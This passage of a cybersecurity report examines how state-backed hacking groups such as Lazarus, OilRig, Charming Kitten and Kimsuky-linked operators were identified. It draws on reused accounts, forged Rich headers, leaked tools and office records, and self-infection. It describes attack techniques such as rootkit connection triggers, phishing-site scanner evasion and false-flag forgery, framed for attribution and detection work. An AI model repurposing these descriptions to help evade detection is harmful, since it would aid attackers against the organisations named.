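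The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged* lists two conspiracy counts, with maximum sentences of five and twenty years. The Treasury also imposed sanctions on Park and Chosun Expo. PBS's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* describes Park's extradition as unlikely because the United States has no formal relations with North Korea.

The complaint came three and a half years after the attack on Sony. One of the reused accounts could in principle have helped much sooner. On 22 September 2014, two months before the attack became public, the user of the watsonhenny account signed up for a file-sharing service at Sony. The sign-up left a trace in Sony's own systems, but only someone who already knew the address was hostile would have seen its significance.

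### Two names for one Iranian hacker

Rocket Kitten was an Iranian espionage group whose targets included exiles, preachers and journalists. Trend Micro's *Rocket Kitten Showing Its Claws* reports that the nickname Wool3n.H4t appeared as the last editor of most of the group's malicious documents and in a build record inside a keylogger, a program that captures what a victim types. A hacking blog under the same nickname had two entries signed "Masoud_pk", which Trend Micro suggested might be the hacker's real name.

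In 2015 Check Point announced that it had unmasked Wool3n.H4t, and it gave a different name, Yaser Balaghi. SC Magazine's *Supposed mastermind behind Rocket Kitten APT identified in research paper* reports that Check Point's researchers found references to the nickname and the real name on developer forums, on the server they were investigating, and in an online tutorial about attacking databases. A résumé in Balaghi's name mentioned designing a phishing system for a "cyber-organization".

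Check Point had more evidence, because several separate sources connected Balaghi to the nickname. Two signed blog posts, by contrast, might come from a friend or from a stranger who had picked the same nickname. Still, the disagreement shows how easily a nickname can lead to the wrong person, who might then face public accusations of spying.

In 2024 American prosecutors charged three Revolutionary Guards employees, one of them named Yaser Balaghi, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). The US Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted* describes how the hackers leaked material stolen from Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The matching name makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that this Balaghi is the man Check Point identified nine years earlier.

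### An author's name in a ransom note

COBALT MIRAGE, another Iranian group, mixes espionage with ransomware attacks for profit. Secureworks' *Opsec Mistakes Reveal COBALT MIRAGE Threat Actors* describes a June 2022 attack in which the group encrypted several of a victim's servers. The group normally left its ransom demand as a plain text file, but this time the operators also copied in a PDF. They later deleted most copies of the PDF, along with tools and logs, but missed a copy in the folder they had been working from. Its metadata listed the author as "ahmad khatibi", the creation date as 17 December 2021 and the time zone as Iran's.

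A LinkedIn profile listed an Ahmad Khatibi as chief executive of Afkar System, an Iranian company. Anyone can type a name into a PDF's author field, so Secureworks looked for corroboration and found it in an accusation from June 2022. Lab_Dookhtegan, an anonymous persona that has leaked Iranian hacking tools since 2019, had accused Khatibi and his company of working for the Guards' intelligence arm. Secureworks believed the PDF's creation date was genuine. If it was, the name was in the file six months before the accusation, so a forger couldn't have copied it from there.

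Secureworks found a second man through a reused nickname. A code-hosting site at an address linked to the group had an account called unkn19wn. The email address used to register Najee Technology's website contained the same nickname, and the registration listed Mansour Ahmadi as the registrant. Iranian company records list Ahmadi as Najee's chief executive. Secureworks linked both companies to the attacks but could not confirm that they worked for the Guards. American prosecutors charged both men in September 2022.

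The operators were careless inside the victim's network too. They set a password they often used, P@ssw0rd1234, and reused the contact details from earlier ransom notes, although Secureworks had published an account of their methods only a month before. A defender who had read it would have had specific signs to look for. This victim would have noticed the attack anyway, because the group encrypted the victim's servers and demanded money.

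### One frame of a video

In October 2020 tens of thousands of American voters received emails threatening them with violence unless they voted for Donald Trump. The emails appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. Some came with a video that seemed to show a member breaking into voter registration systems.

The video's makers had blurred parts of the screen, but one frame, 28 seconds in, still showed the target's internet address. It appeared in the name of the folder where sqlmap, a common tool for breaking into databases, had saved its results. Cable and Thiel, in *Analysis of Wednesday’s foreign election interference announcement*, traced the address to a server in Moldova with no obvious purpose. They thought the break-in was staged, and prosecutors later alleged the same. The hackers had attacked their own server, and the video exposed its address.

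Cable and Thiel, researchers at Stanford, told CISA about the address but could not attribute the video to Iran themselves because they lacked the government's other evidence. According to The Algemeiner's *‘Dumb Mistake’ Exposed Iranian Hand Behind Fake Proud Boys US Election Emails* (2020), government analysts traced the address to earlier Iranian hacking and compared the clues in the video with intercepted communications. Attribution normally takes months, but the United States publicly blamed Iran the day after news of the emails broke.

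The charges came a year later. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Two Iranian Nationals*, from November 2021, names Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, contractors for an Iranian company now called Emennet Pasargad. It doesn't explain how investigators traced a server to the two men. The government also imposed sanctions on them and offered a reward of up to $10 million for information.

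The hackers had downloaded the details of more than 100,000 voters from one state's website before anyone saw the video. They had also broken into a media company, and on the day after the election they tried to get back in with stolen passwords. Access would have given them another outlet for false claims, but the attempt failed because the FBI had already warned the company. The Justice Department does not say whether the mistake in the video contributed to that warning.

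### A forged North Korean fingerprint

Hackers can easily fake some of this evidence, which makes it much less useful. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware called Olympic Destroyer disabled thousands of computers. One of its components contained a Rich header, a little-known record that Microsoft's tools add to a Windows program to list what the developer used to build it. The header was identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus.

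Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* says this match and other similarities led the security company's researchers to conclude preliminarily that Lazarus was responsible. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both say the researchers went back and checked the header against the program itself.

The header indicated that the developer had used Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998, and it had start-up code that only the 2010 version of the tools produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, which showed that someone had copied the Bluenoroff header into the file.

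Another copy of the component, apparently compiled soon after an attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, had a header that looked genuine and lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting down a computer. Securelist suggests that the forgers were in a hurry and forgot to disguise it. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* adds that prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed false flag.

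The header was a good choice for a forger. Shields notes that most 32-bit malware attributed to North Korea was built with Visual C++ 6.0, part of the same 1998 set of tools. He listed this as supporting evidence against the group but warned that it was not conclusive, and he pointed out that Park's résumé mentioned Visual C++. A forger who knows about such a habit can imitate it.

Faking the account records in Park's case would have been far harder. The forger would have had to open an account under the persona's name in 2007, log in from North Korean addresses over several years, and get into accounts that Park used for his ordinary job. The evidence against Khatibi is somewhere in between. The author's name was easy to fake, but the copy seems to have been left behind by accident, and an outside source had named the same man.

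### MuddyWater under a ransomware gang's name

Iranian operators have disguised themselves too, as in the early 2026 intrusion that Rapid7 attributes to MuddyWater with moderate confidence. The intruders contacted employees through Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens. They had employees type passwords into text files and register the intruders' devices for the company's multi-factor authentication. After copying data, they demanded a ransom in the name of Chaos, a criminal gang, and later published stolen files on the gang's website.

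Several details didn't fit. The intruders never encrypted any files, although Chaos normally does. They also told staff to look on their desktops for a note with login details for a negotiation chat, but Rapid7 could not find such a note on any machine.

The link to Iran depends mainly on a certificate in the name of "Donald Gay", which the intruders had used to sign their malware. Rapid7 considers it a shared resource within MuddyWater's toolkit. The malware also contacted a domain that researchers had connected to the group earlier in the year. The certificate is weaker evidence because of a dispute over whether MuddyWater shares such certificates with a criminal supplier's other customers, so moderate confidence in the link seems about right.

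Rapid7 suggests that the ransom demand may have served to distract the victim's defenders while remote-access tools stayed in place. The malware was less carefully made. Its developer hid some of the text inside it but left commands and file paths readable, which helped security software recognise it. A victim can detect this kind of carelessness, but the intruders still stole the data.

### Whether naming operators changed what they did

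American officials have charged foreign hackers partly in the hope of shaming the governments behind them, PBS reports. The company behind the 2020 election emails appears to have kept operating despite both sanctions and charges. The Treasury first sanctioned it in 2019, when it was called Net Peygard Samavat, according to Willkie, and it ran the election operation the following year. In October 2022, eleven months after Kazemi and Kashian were charged, an FBI notice reproduced in Dissent's *Iranian Cyber Group Emennet Pasargad Conducting Hack-and-Leak Operations Using False-Flag Personas* (2022) described the group's operations as ongoing, with targets mainly in Israel.

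Two years later the group was still active. The FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024) reports that it had been using a new company name, new methods and many cover personas. These changes are some evidence of adaptation, but it's hard to say how much the charges contributed, because sanctions also give a company reason to change its name and hackers update their methods anyway.

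MuddyWater may be a clearer example. In late 2025 researchers linked the group to an attack on an Israeli organisation, carried out under the name of the ransomware gang Qilin, and publicly attributed it to Iran's intelligence ministry. Rapid7 considers it plausible that MuddyWater switched to the Chaos name as a result. If so, public exposure led the operators to change their disguise but not to give up this kind of attack.

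Some operators barely react, as COBALT MIRAGE's habits in June 2022 suggest. In *OopsSec*, a conference talk on hackers' mistakes, Bar (2023) uses the working assumption that groups won't necessarily fix such lapses even after a leak or takedown. The Iranian cases fit that assumption, though operators sometimes change the parts of an operation that outsiders have publicly identified. None of the sanctions or charges is known to have ended a group's operations.

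## Leaked tools, workstations and office records

Three leaks gave outsiders far more than the name and handful of accounts that an investigator might find by following a reused email address. In 2019 someone published the hacking tools of OilRig, an Iranian espionage group also called APT34. In August 2025 two hackers released the contents of a workstation that they attributed to a Kimsuky operator. Less than two months later, Charming Kitten's internal files, including timesheets and purchase records, began to appear on GitHub.

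### The OilRig leak

In mid-March 2019 an anonymous user of several hacking forums claimed to have OilRig's internal files. A second persona, Lab Dookhtegan, soon began posting them on Twitter and Telegram. *Behind the Scenes with OilRig*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the leak included nearly 13,000 stolen sets of login details, two backdoors and the server programs that controlled them, and links to more than 100 web shells. The web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a hacked web server through a browser, were on the sites of 87 organisations in 26 countries. Other leaked documents named individual operators.

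Unit 42 had been collecting OilRig's malware from victims since 2016, so it could compare the leaked tools with its own samples. Glimpse, a leaked backdoor, was related to malware Unit 42 had found in an attack on a Middle Eastern government. HyperShell, a web shell, contained a second, password-protected web shell. Unit 42 had seen this arrangement before but couldn't extract the inner shell without the operators' password. The leaked copy displayed its password to anyone who visited the page without entering one. The researchers used it and found a web shell that closely matched one they had described in 2017.

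Another check was possible using a screenshot of an account at a hosting company, which showed a server that had been running for 194 days. If the date in the file's name was right, the server had been up since at least 16 September 2018. Eight days after that date, Unit 42 saw one of OilRig's targets try to download malware from the same address. To fake the screenshot, a forger would have had to know which server the group was using that month.

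Chronicle, a security company owned by Google's parent, also confirmed that the tools were OilRig's, according to Duo's *Someone is Leaking an Iranian Hacking Group’s Arsenal*. The operators' names are less certain, because Unit 42 could not check them or rule out that someone had altered part of the material. A leaker who wanted to smear somebody could easily include a false name with genuine tools.

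The files included instructions for the group's staff. One guide explained step by step how to hijack DNS records, which sends people who type a real website's address to a server the hackers control. A late version of HighShell, another web shell, could connect to a list of computers on a victim's network and compress everything in the users' desktop, documents and downloads folders. It first checked that the hacked server had 30 gigabytes free, so its developer evidently expected to collect a lot of data.

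The developers also made mistakes. HighShell had a feature apparently meant to warn operators if anyone had tampered with the program, but every known copy displays the warning, perhaps because the developer changed the program and forgot to update the feature. Securelist's *OilRig’s Poison Frog* describes a sample that didn't run properly because someone had typed "Poweeershell.exe", and many others that still contained the path of the developer's folder. Such mistakes help researchers who already have the file but would do little to alert a victim who doesn't know it is there.

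KELA, a threat intelligence company, writes that the leak briefly stalled OilRig's operations before the group upgraded its tools and resumed. Check Point Research's *Iran’s APT34 Returns with an Updated Arsenal* (2021) describes one of the new tools, a backdoor called SideTwist, used against what appeared to be a Lebanese target. OilRig had been rewriting its malware since the leak to avoid detection, but it kept many old habits. It still sent fake job offers and hid commands in the code of pages that imitated well-known websites. Its malicious document still checked whether the computer had a mouse, since the automated systems that analyse suspicious files often lack one. It also reused an odd variable name, "beacher", from a 2018 campaign.

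Those habits let researchers recognise the group for years. Check Point Research's *Targeted Iranian Attacks Against Iraqi Government Infrastructure* (2024) again connects new malware to OilRig's older families. But in 2021 the researchers started from a document that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware archive. They recognised OilRig's style after they had the file, so the style helped with attribution more than with detection.

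### An operator's workstation in *Phrack*

The hacker magazine *Phrack* published the second leak in August 2025. In *APT Down* (2025), two pseudonymous hackers, Saber and cyb0rg, describe files they copied around 10 June from the virtual machine and rented server of an operator they call Kim. The files totalled 8.9 gigabytes, according to SC Media's *Alleged Kimsuky data exposed by hackers*.

Kim's machine held about 20,000 browser history entries, the source code of several backdoors and a manual for one of them. It also held the code of the South Korean foreign ministry's email system, passwords from the mobile operator LG Uplus, and thousands of certificates and keys that South Korean officials use to sign documents. A log from 11 May showed Kim's tools querying a government portal that can't be reached from the public internet, so that intrusion was at least a month old when Saber and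 cyb0rg copied the files.

Some of this material can be checked against outside records. A log on Kim's server listed the addresses of phishing targets, including staff of South Korea's prosecution service. Two of those addresses also appear, encoded, in links that VirusTotal had recorded for a domain connected to Kim's infrastructure. An attack program on the workstation used the same commands that Mandiant had seen in real intrusions. Several security companies have analysed the files and disagreed about whose they were, but not about whether they were real.

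Kim secured his own systems poorly. He kept passwords in a Word document, and one of them, 1qaz2wsx, is two neighbouring columns of keys on a keyboard. His virtual machine could read the main drive of the computer it ran on, so anyone who broke into the virtual machine could also copy that drive. The public record for one of his phishing domains contained an email address that he also used to rent servers. The control page of his phishing software had a password, but a visitor could bypass it by sending a cookie that was the same on every site.

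He was much more careful with the tools he used against victims. His phishing site collected their passwords and then sent them to a page on the real website that always displayed a login error, so they would assume they had mistyped. The site also blocked addresses belonging to companies such as Google and Trend Micro, which might otherwise have found it.

His tool for servers was a rootkit, malware that hides itself in the core of the operating system. It checked connections to the server's ordinary services for a secret combination of numbers, and when it found one, it took over that connection and gave the operator control. It therefore didn't need to open a new port, which an administrator might spot. According to the manual, translated in DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025), the usual tools for finding rootkits can't detect it. Saber and cyb0rg disagree and call it trivial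 to detect for someone checking the infected machine, though somebody would have to suspect the machine first.

This is unusually direct evidence on the second premise of the argument from carelessness, that operators who are sloppy about their own secrets are also sloppy inside a victim's network. Kim was sloppy about his own secrets but had well-designed tools for working inside victims' networks. He is only one operator, and other people may have built his tools, but a state hacking service normally provides its operators with tools.

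Kim doesn't seem to have noticed that he had been hacked. He registered another phishing domain on 13 June, and his logins for the rented server and the domain company still worked on the morning of publication, about two months after the copying. There is little public evidence of what he did afterwards.

Saber and cyb0rg warned Kim's victims but not Kim. *Phrack*'s staff list a message to South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command on 16 June, and others to LG Uplus and the Ministry of Unification on 17 July. The only replies came from anonymous people. The warnings went out while Kim was still active, but they resulted from the two hackers breaking into his computer, not from anything he did inside the victims' networks.

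### Whose operator was Kim?

Saber and cyb0rg linked Kim to Kimsuky for several reasons. He had the configuration for a web domain used in Operation Covert Stalker, a phishing campaign that the South Korean company AhnLab attributes to the group. Another of his domains differed by one letter from a domain in a 2022 campaign that Saber and cyb0rg also link to Kimsuky. He targeted the Ministry of Unification, as Kimsuky regularly does, and he had the kind of government certificates that the group's malware Troll Stealer collects. His system was set to Korean, and he worked from about 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pyongyang time.

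Most of these clues are weak on their own. Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025) points out that hackers sometimes re-register domains that another group has abandoned, and that China has its own reasons to spy on South Korea's unification ministry. The working hours fit China almost as well, since 9 to 5 in Pyongyang is 8 to 4 in Beijing. A hacker who attacks South Korean offices might also set his clock to Seoul time, which is the same as Pyongyang time.

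In *Detailed Analysis of Phrack’s APT Down* (2025), S2W, another South Korean company, found some overlap between Kim's servers and Kimsuky's, but the timing and the way he had set them up didn't fit the group. It also found too little evidence to conclude that anyone had taken the certificates with Troll Stealer.

The evidence that Kim was Chinese is stronger. He translated Korean into simplified Chinese, read Chinese websites without translating them, and wrote his code comments in Chinese. He used Baidu Cloud, which requires a verified identity document. He also browsed Taiwanese government and military sites, which North Korea has little reason to care about. He had an attack program that Mandiant associates with UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group. The program targets Ivanti's VPN devices, and its developers wrote in the documentation that users should get in touch if it failed,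 so he may have had a contact among them.

Saber and cyb0rg note that Kim took off China's Dragon Boat Festival, from 31 May to 2 June 2025, although those were normal working days in North Korea. This popular argument is weaker than it looks, because 31 May was a Saturday and Kim missed only one weekday, Monday 2 June. AhnLab's *Larva-25010* gives the argument broader support, reporting no activity on weekends or public holidays.

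The analysts reached these conclusions:

| Analyst | Who Kim was |
|---|---|
| Saber and cyb0rg | A member of Kimsuky, probably Chinese, who served both countries |
| DomainTools | A North Korean operator who relied on Chinese infrastructure and perhaps worked from China |
| AhnLab | A Chinese speaker who knew no Korean and collaborated with Kimsuky |
| Intel 471 | A native Chinese speaker, slightly more likely to serve Chinese interests than North Korean ones |
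| S2W | Unlikely to be directly associated with Kimsuky |

Saber's own view on whether the hacker belonged to Kimsuky seems to have been unsettled. A post from the day after the release, reproduced by SQ Magazine (2025), describes a "Chinese/North Korean state actor mimicking Kimsuky", which is hard to reconcile with the hacker being a member.

DomainTools makes the fullest case that the thief was North Korean, and much of it rests on the Korean text in the files. But a lot of that text would be there whoever the thief was. The password logs marked "change complete" in Korean came from victims' systems, and anyone extracting text from scanned Korean documents would set the software to Korean. North Korean hackers often work from Chinese border cities, which is how DomainTools explains the Chinese websites. But this doesn't explain why the thief used Google to translate Korean, which a North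 Korean would not need to do.

Kim was therefore very probably a native Chinese speaker. The evidence comes from months of ordinary browsing on his own machine, where he had little reason to pretend. His employer is less certain. He could have been a contractor working for both countries, or part of a Chinese unit whose goals happened to match Kimsuky's. Either way, the *Phrack* files are very weak evidence of North Korean mistakes. They still show that a state-linked operator can use stealthy tools while having poor security habits on his own workstation.

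### Charming Kitten's office files

The first Charming Kitten files appeared on 30 September 2025, according to the security company Gatewatcher. The leaker released more in batches over the following weeks. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed* traces the files to Department 40, part of the counterintelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards' Intelligence Organization. The department had about 60 agents, who formally worked for three front companies. Their duties went beyond hacking, and the department's documents list collecting intelligence for assassinations among its priorities.

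The security company CloudSEK (2025) examined the first files and judged the leak credible. The documents were in Persian, used the Iranian calendar and recorded work during Tehran office hours, though a competent forger would get those details right. The technical material and building entry records are more persuasive because faking them all consistently would take a lot of work. One batch contained the complete source code of BellaCiao, malware that the security company Bitdefender had already analysed, and the department's list of servers included some that BellaCiao had used in attacks. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) adds that the times staff entered and left the building matched bursts of phishing and hacking.

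The reports show hacking run as office work. Operators logged their hours and tasks, and supervisors added comments such as "retrain on template variance". One operator, listed as Majid, recorded about 150 hours of work a month. He spent much of it on fake shops, advertisements and social media accounts, and the platforms kept stopping him. Microsoft suspended his accounts over phone verification, and Facebook restricted others after detecting a card subject to sanctions. He needed four to six SIM cards for each platform. These detections came from companies whose services he was abusing, not from the people he wanted to hack.

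DomainTools argues that output targets pushed operators to neglect their own security in order to send more lures and steal passwords faster. This is plausible, because a supervisor can count stolen passwords more easily than the investigations that a careful operator avoided. But the forms only show what managers measured, and they don't prove that operators cut corners as a result.

DomainTools also seems to have misdated some of the reports. It dates a series marked with months of the Iranian year 1403 to the summer of 2022, but that year ran from March 2024 to March 2025. CloudSEK dates the series to 2024, so the habits recorded in it were quite recent when the leak began.

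The purchase records show how the operators routinely obtained servers. An operator invented a persona, opened a ProtonMail address for it, registered a domain and rented a cheap European server with cryptocurrency. "Maja Bosman" bought hosting in December 2022, and "Levis Cross" bought it from the same company at a similar price in April 2023. To the seller, they would have looked like unrelated small customers. The operators often left a new server idle for weeks before using it.

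The operators recorded all of this in one place. Their main spreadsheet had about 170 filled rows, with more than 50 ProtonMail identities and over 80 passwords in plain text. DomainTools says the operators never used a persona twice, but it also found the same three ProtonMail addresses in Charming Kitten's correspondence and Moses Staff's hosting records. Moses Staff had presented itself as an independent group of activists that leaked stolen Israeli data. The department's spreadsheet listed one of the group's web domains alongside the others.

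The office probably needed a list like this to renew its servers on time. An outsider who saw only one purchase would have learned very little, but anyone who obtained the spreadsheet could connect years of operations.

The files are less reassuring about victims' networks. CloudSEK describes a team that began exploiting a flaw in ConnectWise remote-access software within 24 hours of its disclosure. Another operator's report, from the winter of 2024–25, covers an intrusion at Qistas, a legal services company. He had taken control of its whole Windows network, got past security products from Sophos and Trend Micro, and copied more than 74 gigabytes of data. He still had access when he wrote the report.

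The case is some evidence that this group's sloppy office habits would not soon get it caught. The operator had already copied a large amount of data, and by his own account nobody had removed him. However, operators have reason to exaggerate when reporting to a supervisor, and a law firm's supplier may have had nobody watching its alerts.

The department was slow to react to the leak. DomainTools reports that servers and passwords from the files remained accessible for weeks afterward. The department's later activity is harder to trace. SecurityWeek's *Iranian APT Targets Aviation, Software Companies With Updated Tools* describes continued attacks in 2026 by Nimbus Manticore, which some researchers believe is a subgroup of Charming Kitten. Nobody has shown that Nimbus Manticore's operators belong to Department 40, so these attacks are weak evidence that the department survived.

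### Carelessness, betrayal or a break-in

The operators exposed by a leak may not have been careless, so it matters how the files got out. How OilRig's files got out is not publicly known. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian Espionage Group's Hacking Tools Posted on Telegram*, the leaker told ZDNet that he had worked on one of the group's campaigns, and he seemed to hold a grudge against Iran's intelligence ministry. ZDNet also thought he might be an agent of a foreign intelligence service (Packt Hub, 2019). Unit 42 thought an outsider just as likely as a whistleblower. Some of the leaked screenshots seemed to show destructive attacks on OilRig's servers, which suggests that the leaker, or someone helping him, wanted to damage the group as well as expose it.

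The source of the Charming Kitten files is unclear too. They included internal chats, staff photographs and attendance records, so the leaker either worked there or had got deep into the department's network. He wrote that he wanted to eliminate the group, which could be the view of a disgruntled employee or of an enemy intelligence service pretending to be one.

The *Phrack* leak was a break-in. Kim's weak passwords may have made it easier, but Saber and cyb0rg don't explain how they got in.

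A well-run service can suffer a leak too. The US National Security Agency lost hacking tools to a group called the Shadow Brokers, a case that Tom's Hardware compares with OilRig's. Few people would conclude from that leak that the agency's operators are easy to detect inside a foreign network. An employee's decision to betray his office depends on his pay, his politics and how his superiors treat him. If a group that is hard to detect is about as likely to have a traitor as one that is easy to detect, learning that a group had a traitor should hardly change estimates of how detectable it is.

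Department 40's habits made its leak worse. Better compartmentalization would have limited what a single insider could take, and a more alert office would have shut down its servers the same day.

### How a leaked tool becomes a detection rule

Leaks can help defenders catch later intrusions, even when they reveal little about how much detectable activity a group generates. Researchers studying an attack usually have only the part of the malware installed on the victim's machine. A leak may add the source code, the command server's software, and the settings that operators tend to leave unchanged.

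An analyst who has these looks for something the tool always contains or does that ordinary software doesn't, such as an unusual piece of text or a particular sequence of commands. The analyst writes a rule to detect it, often in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files, and tests the rule on large collections of harmless and malicious files. If the rule works, security software can apply it on customers' computers.

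After the OilRig leak, researchers at Kaspersky searched their archives with a YARA rule and found more samples of Poison Frog, one of the two leaked backdoors, including what they believe were some of the earliest. One contained a version of the backdoor only 59 lines long. A rule can therefore uncover old infections as well as new ones, and the group can't hide the old ones by rewriting the tool, because those files are already in the archive.

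Charming Kitten's files show that the department's operators controlled web shells with a program that hid commands in the part of a web request where a browser normally states its user's preferred language. The program also added a fixed piece of text to every request. DomainTools recommends that defenders search network traffic for this text, which is a precise sign of the operators' activity.

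Some leaked details make poor detection rules. Two backdoors in the *Phrack* files recognise their operator by the random number that a computer sends when it starts an encrypted connection. The first, which Saber and cyb0rg call Bushfire, checks whether the number's first three bytes match a code chosen for that installation. A defender who doesn't know the code can only check whether those bytes are all letters or digits. About 238,000 (62 × 62 × 62) of the 16.8 million possible values fit that pattern, so roughly one ordinary connection in 70 would match by chance. On a server with a million connections a day, the rule would produce about 14,000 daily false alarms.

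The second backdoor, SpawnChimera, requires the first four bytes to be a checksum of the other 28. An ordinary connection would pass that test about once in 4.3 billion tries, so on the same server the rule would raise a false alarm about once every 12 years.

Operators can defeat a detection rule by changing the feature it depends on. Kim's rootkit had already partly changed in this way before the leak. Older code contained fixed keys, while the newer version created new ones for each installation, so a rule built on the old keys would miss it. But the developers had kept the same master password and list of secret connection numbers, so a rule based on those would have worked until someone read the article and changed them.

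How quickly this happens depends on the group. OilRig's backdoors changed after 2019, so rules written for the exact leaked files would have caught less and less. Rules based on habits that change more slowly, such as the check for a mouse, could last longer, but they may also flag harmless programs that do the same things. A department that leaves its servers running for weeks after a leak gives defenders more time.

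Publishing source code also lets other hackers use it. Datadog Security Labs describes an unrelated attack toolkit whose source code appeared on GitHub in May 2026. GitHub removed it shortly afterwards, but several people had already copied it. Anyone can likewise build BellaCiao from its leaked code now, so, as with rented malware, finding it no longer shows who the intruder is. If the intruder has modified the code, a detection rule written for the original may not work.

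Hackers also pass code to each other without a leak. Iran Threats' *Flying Kitten to Rocket Kitten, A Case of Ambiguity and Shared Code* found that two supposedly separate Iranian groups had exchanged source code and probably shared members.

Rules for malware also miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses only programs already on the computer, because he leaves no leaked tool for them to detect. OilRig relied heavily on stolen passwords, and Unit 42 warns that an intruder who logs in as a real employee is much harder to detect than one who uses custom tools.

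## Haste, self-infection and AI-written tools

North Korea's busiest crews expose some of their own tools. The hackers behind Contagious Interview hide malware in fake job tests and upload malicious packages to public registries such as npm, where anyone can inspect them. In September 2026, agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany reported that the campaign had compromised at least 30,000 devices and stolen at least $10.71 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). That is about $360 per device, a rough ratio because both figures are minimums, but it suggests why the crews need so many victims and can't spend long on each.

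### Traces of hurried work

The pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76, in *INSIDE THE MACHINE*, lists several shortcuts in the campaign's malware. Some would help a defender much more than others.

InvisibleFerret, a Python program that gives operators control of an infected computer, sends web requests with the user agent "python-requests/2.25.1". A user agent is a label that normally identifies the software making a request, and this one is the default in a popular Python library. cyberwarrior76 considers the traffic trivial to identify. That would be true on an accountant's laptop, but these crews infect the computers of developers, who may run many harmless programs built on the same library.

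The operators also lock archives of stolen files with a default password, "2024". A victim who finds a leftover archive can open it and see what the thieves took, though the thieves probably have their copy by then. The malware disguises its command server's address by splitting it into pieces encoded in Base64, a standard way of representing data as ordinary characters. An analyst can undo this in moments, but only after someone suspects the file.

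Publishing unhidden malware in a public registry is a mistake more useful to defenders, because security companies scan new packages and can get one removed before many people install it. The crews respond by uploading more packages, and cyberwarrior76 describes waves of hundreds at a time.

It's harder to establish how much of this comes from pressure to produce results. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) gives an unusually close view of one cell of fake IT workers, whose members invited McKenzie into two of their Slack workspaces. A new recruit called Jasmine had no technical skills and had never done a job interview. Within days the cell gave her a persona, a quota of accounts to build over two to three weeks, and an interview with a client's chief executive. A recruit like her will make mistakes through inexperience as well as haste. Managers at Charming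 Kitten also push for volume, through output targets.

The shortcuts may also be a sensible choice. cyberwarrior76 argues that the crews accept detection as a normal part of the work, since new servers and personas are cheap and there are always more developers looking for work. An operator who can replace everything he loses gains little by changing a default label. North Korean teams also differ in how careful they are. Kudelski Security's *DPRK Fake IT Workers* finds that one of the two clusters of operators it compares does more to hide the addresses behind its command servers.

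### When operators infect themselves

BeaverTail and similar programs collect saved passwords, login keys and wallet files from any computer that runs them, including the developer's own. To test a new version safely, the developer needs a separate machine with no real accounts on it. If he uses his everyday computer, the malware copies his passwords to the command server alongside the victims'. BitMEX's researchers had found records from attackers' test machines in an open database, although the records contained only basic details about each computer.

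Infostealers spread by other criminals also infect operators' computers, and the operators' passwords then appear in the stolen data that security companies search. Hudson Rock's *Exclusive Look Inside a Compromised North Korean APT Machine* describes a computer infected with LummaC2, a widely used infostealer. Its user was evidently a North Korean malware developer. He had professional programming software and a tool that makes programs harder for antivirus software to analyse, and he had set up a web address that looked like a Zoom download site. His VPN gave him an American internet address, but his browser was set to simplified Chinese and he had been translating text into Korean.

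The stolen logins included a Gmail address, trevorgreer9312, that Silent Push had found someone used to register bybit-assessment.com a few hours before the Bybit theft. Hudson Rock describes the machine as linked to the biggest heist in history, but thinks its user probably belonged to a separate subgroup. The domain name sounds like one of Contagious Interview's fake job tests, and cyberwarrior76 notes that a team from that campaign reportedly targeted Bybit separately from the thieves. The address is therefore decent evidence that the developer's colleagues had tried to attack Bybit, but only weak evidence that they took part in the theft.

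Another infection exposed a North Korean operative inside Gate.us, an American cryptocurrency exchange. According to Hudson Rock's *How One Infostealer Infection Solved a Global Supply Chain Mystery*, the operative joined video calls with a compliance supplier about the exchange's checks against money laundering. An exchange watching only for intruders could easily miss such an employee, but the operative's infected computer gave outsiders evidence that the exchange was unlikely to find on its own network.

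### Stykas inside the command servers

Vangelis Stykas, a Greek researcher and chief technology officer of the security company Kumio, got into several of the campaign's command servers around October 2024. He kept access for about 22 months, until he presented his findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Два года в тылу врага* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Stykas studied about five terabytes of data and could read some of the operators' messages on Slack and Discord.

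Accounts differ on how Stykas got in. According to cyberwarrior76, operators had infected their own workstations, which opened a route to the shared servers. Antipov mentions the servers first, then adds that some operators had infected their own computers, which gave Stykas access to their workstations and chats. Stykas has not disclosed his method.

One detail favours Antipov's order of events. RedUSERS's *Investigador revela el alcance de los ataques informáticos de Corea del norte* (2026) reports that the operators had infected themselves with their own malware. Malware sends stolen data to the people running it, so the operators' passwords would have gone to their own servers, where Stykas could most easily have found them once he already had access. Self-infection could still have come first if the operators had also caught a stranger's infostealer, or had left a database open as BitMEX's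 attackers did. But the self-infection may only have widened access that Stykas had gained in some other way.

Price, in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, and Privacy Guides' *North Korean Hackers Breached Over 1,600 Organizations Worldwide* give very different figures for the campaign's reach, because they are counting different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
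|---|---|
| About 96,000 | Developers' computers that the campaign hit through malicious npm packages |
| More than 1,500 | Compromised computers that Stykas's team examined |
| 1,640 | Companies, in 57 countries, that Stykas identified as compromised from the attackers' data |
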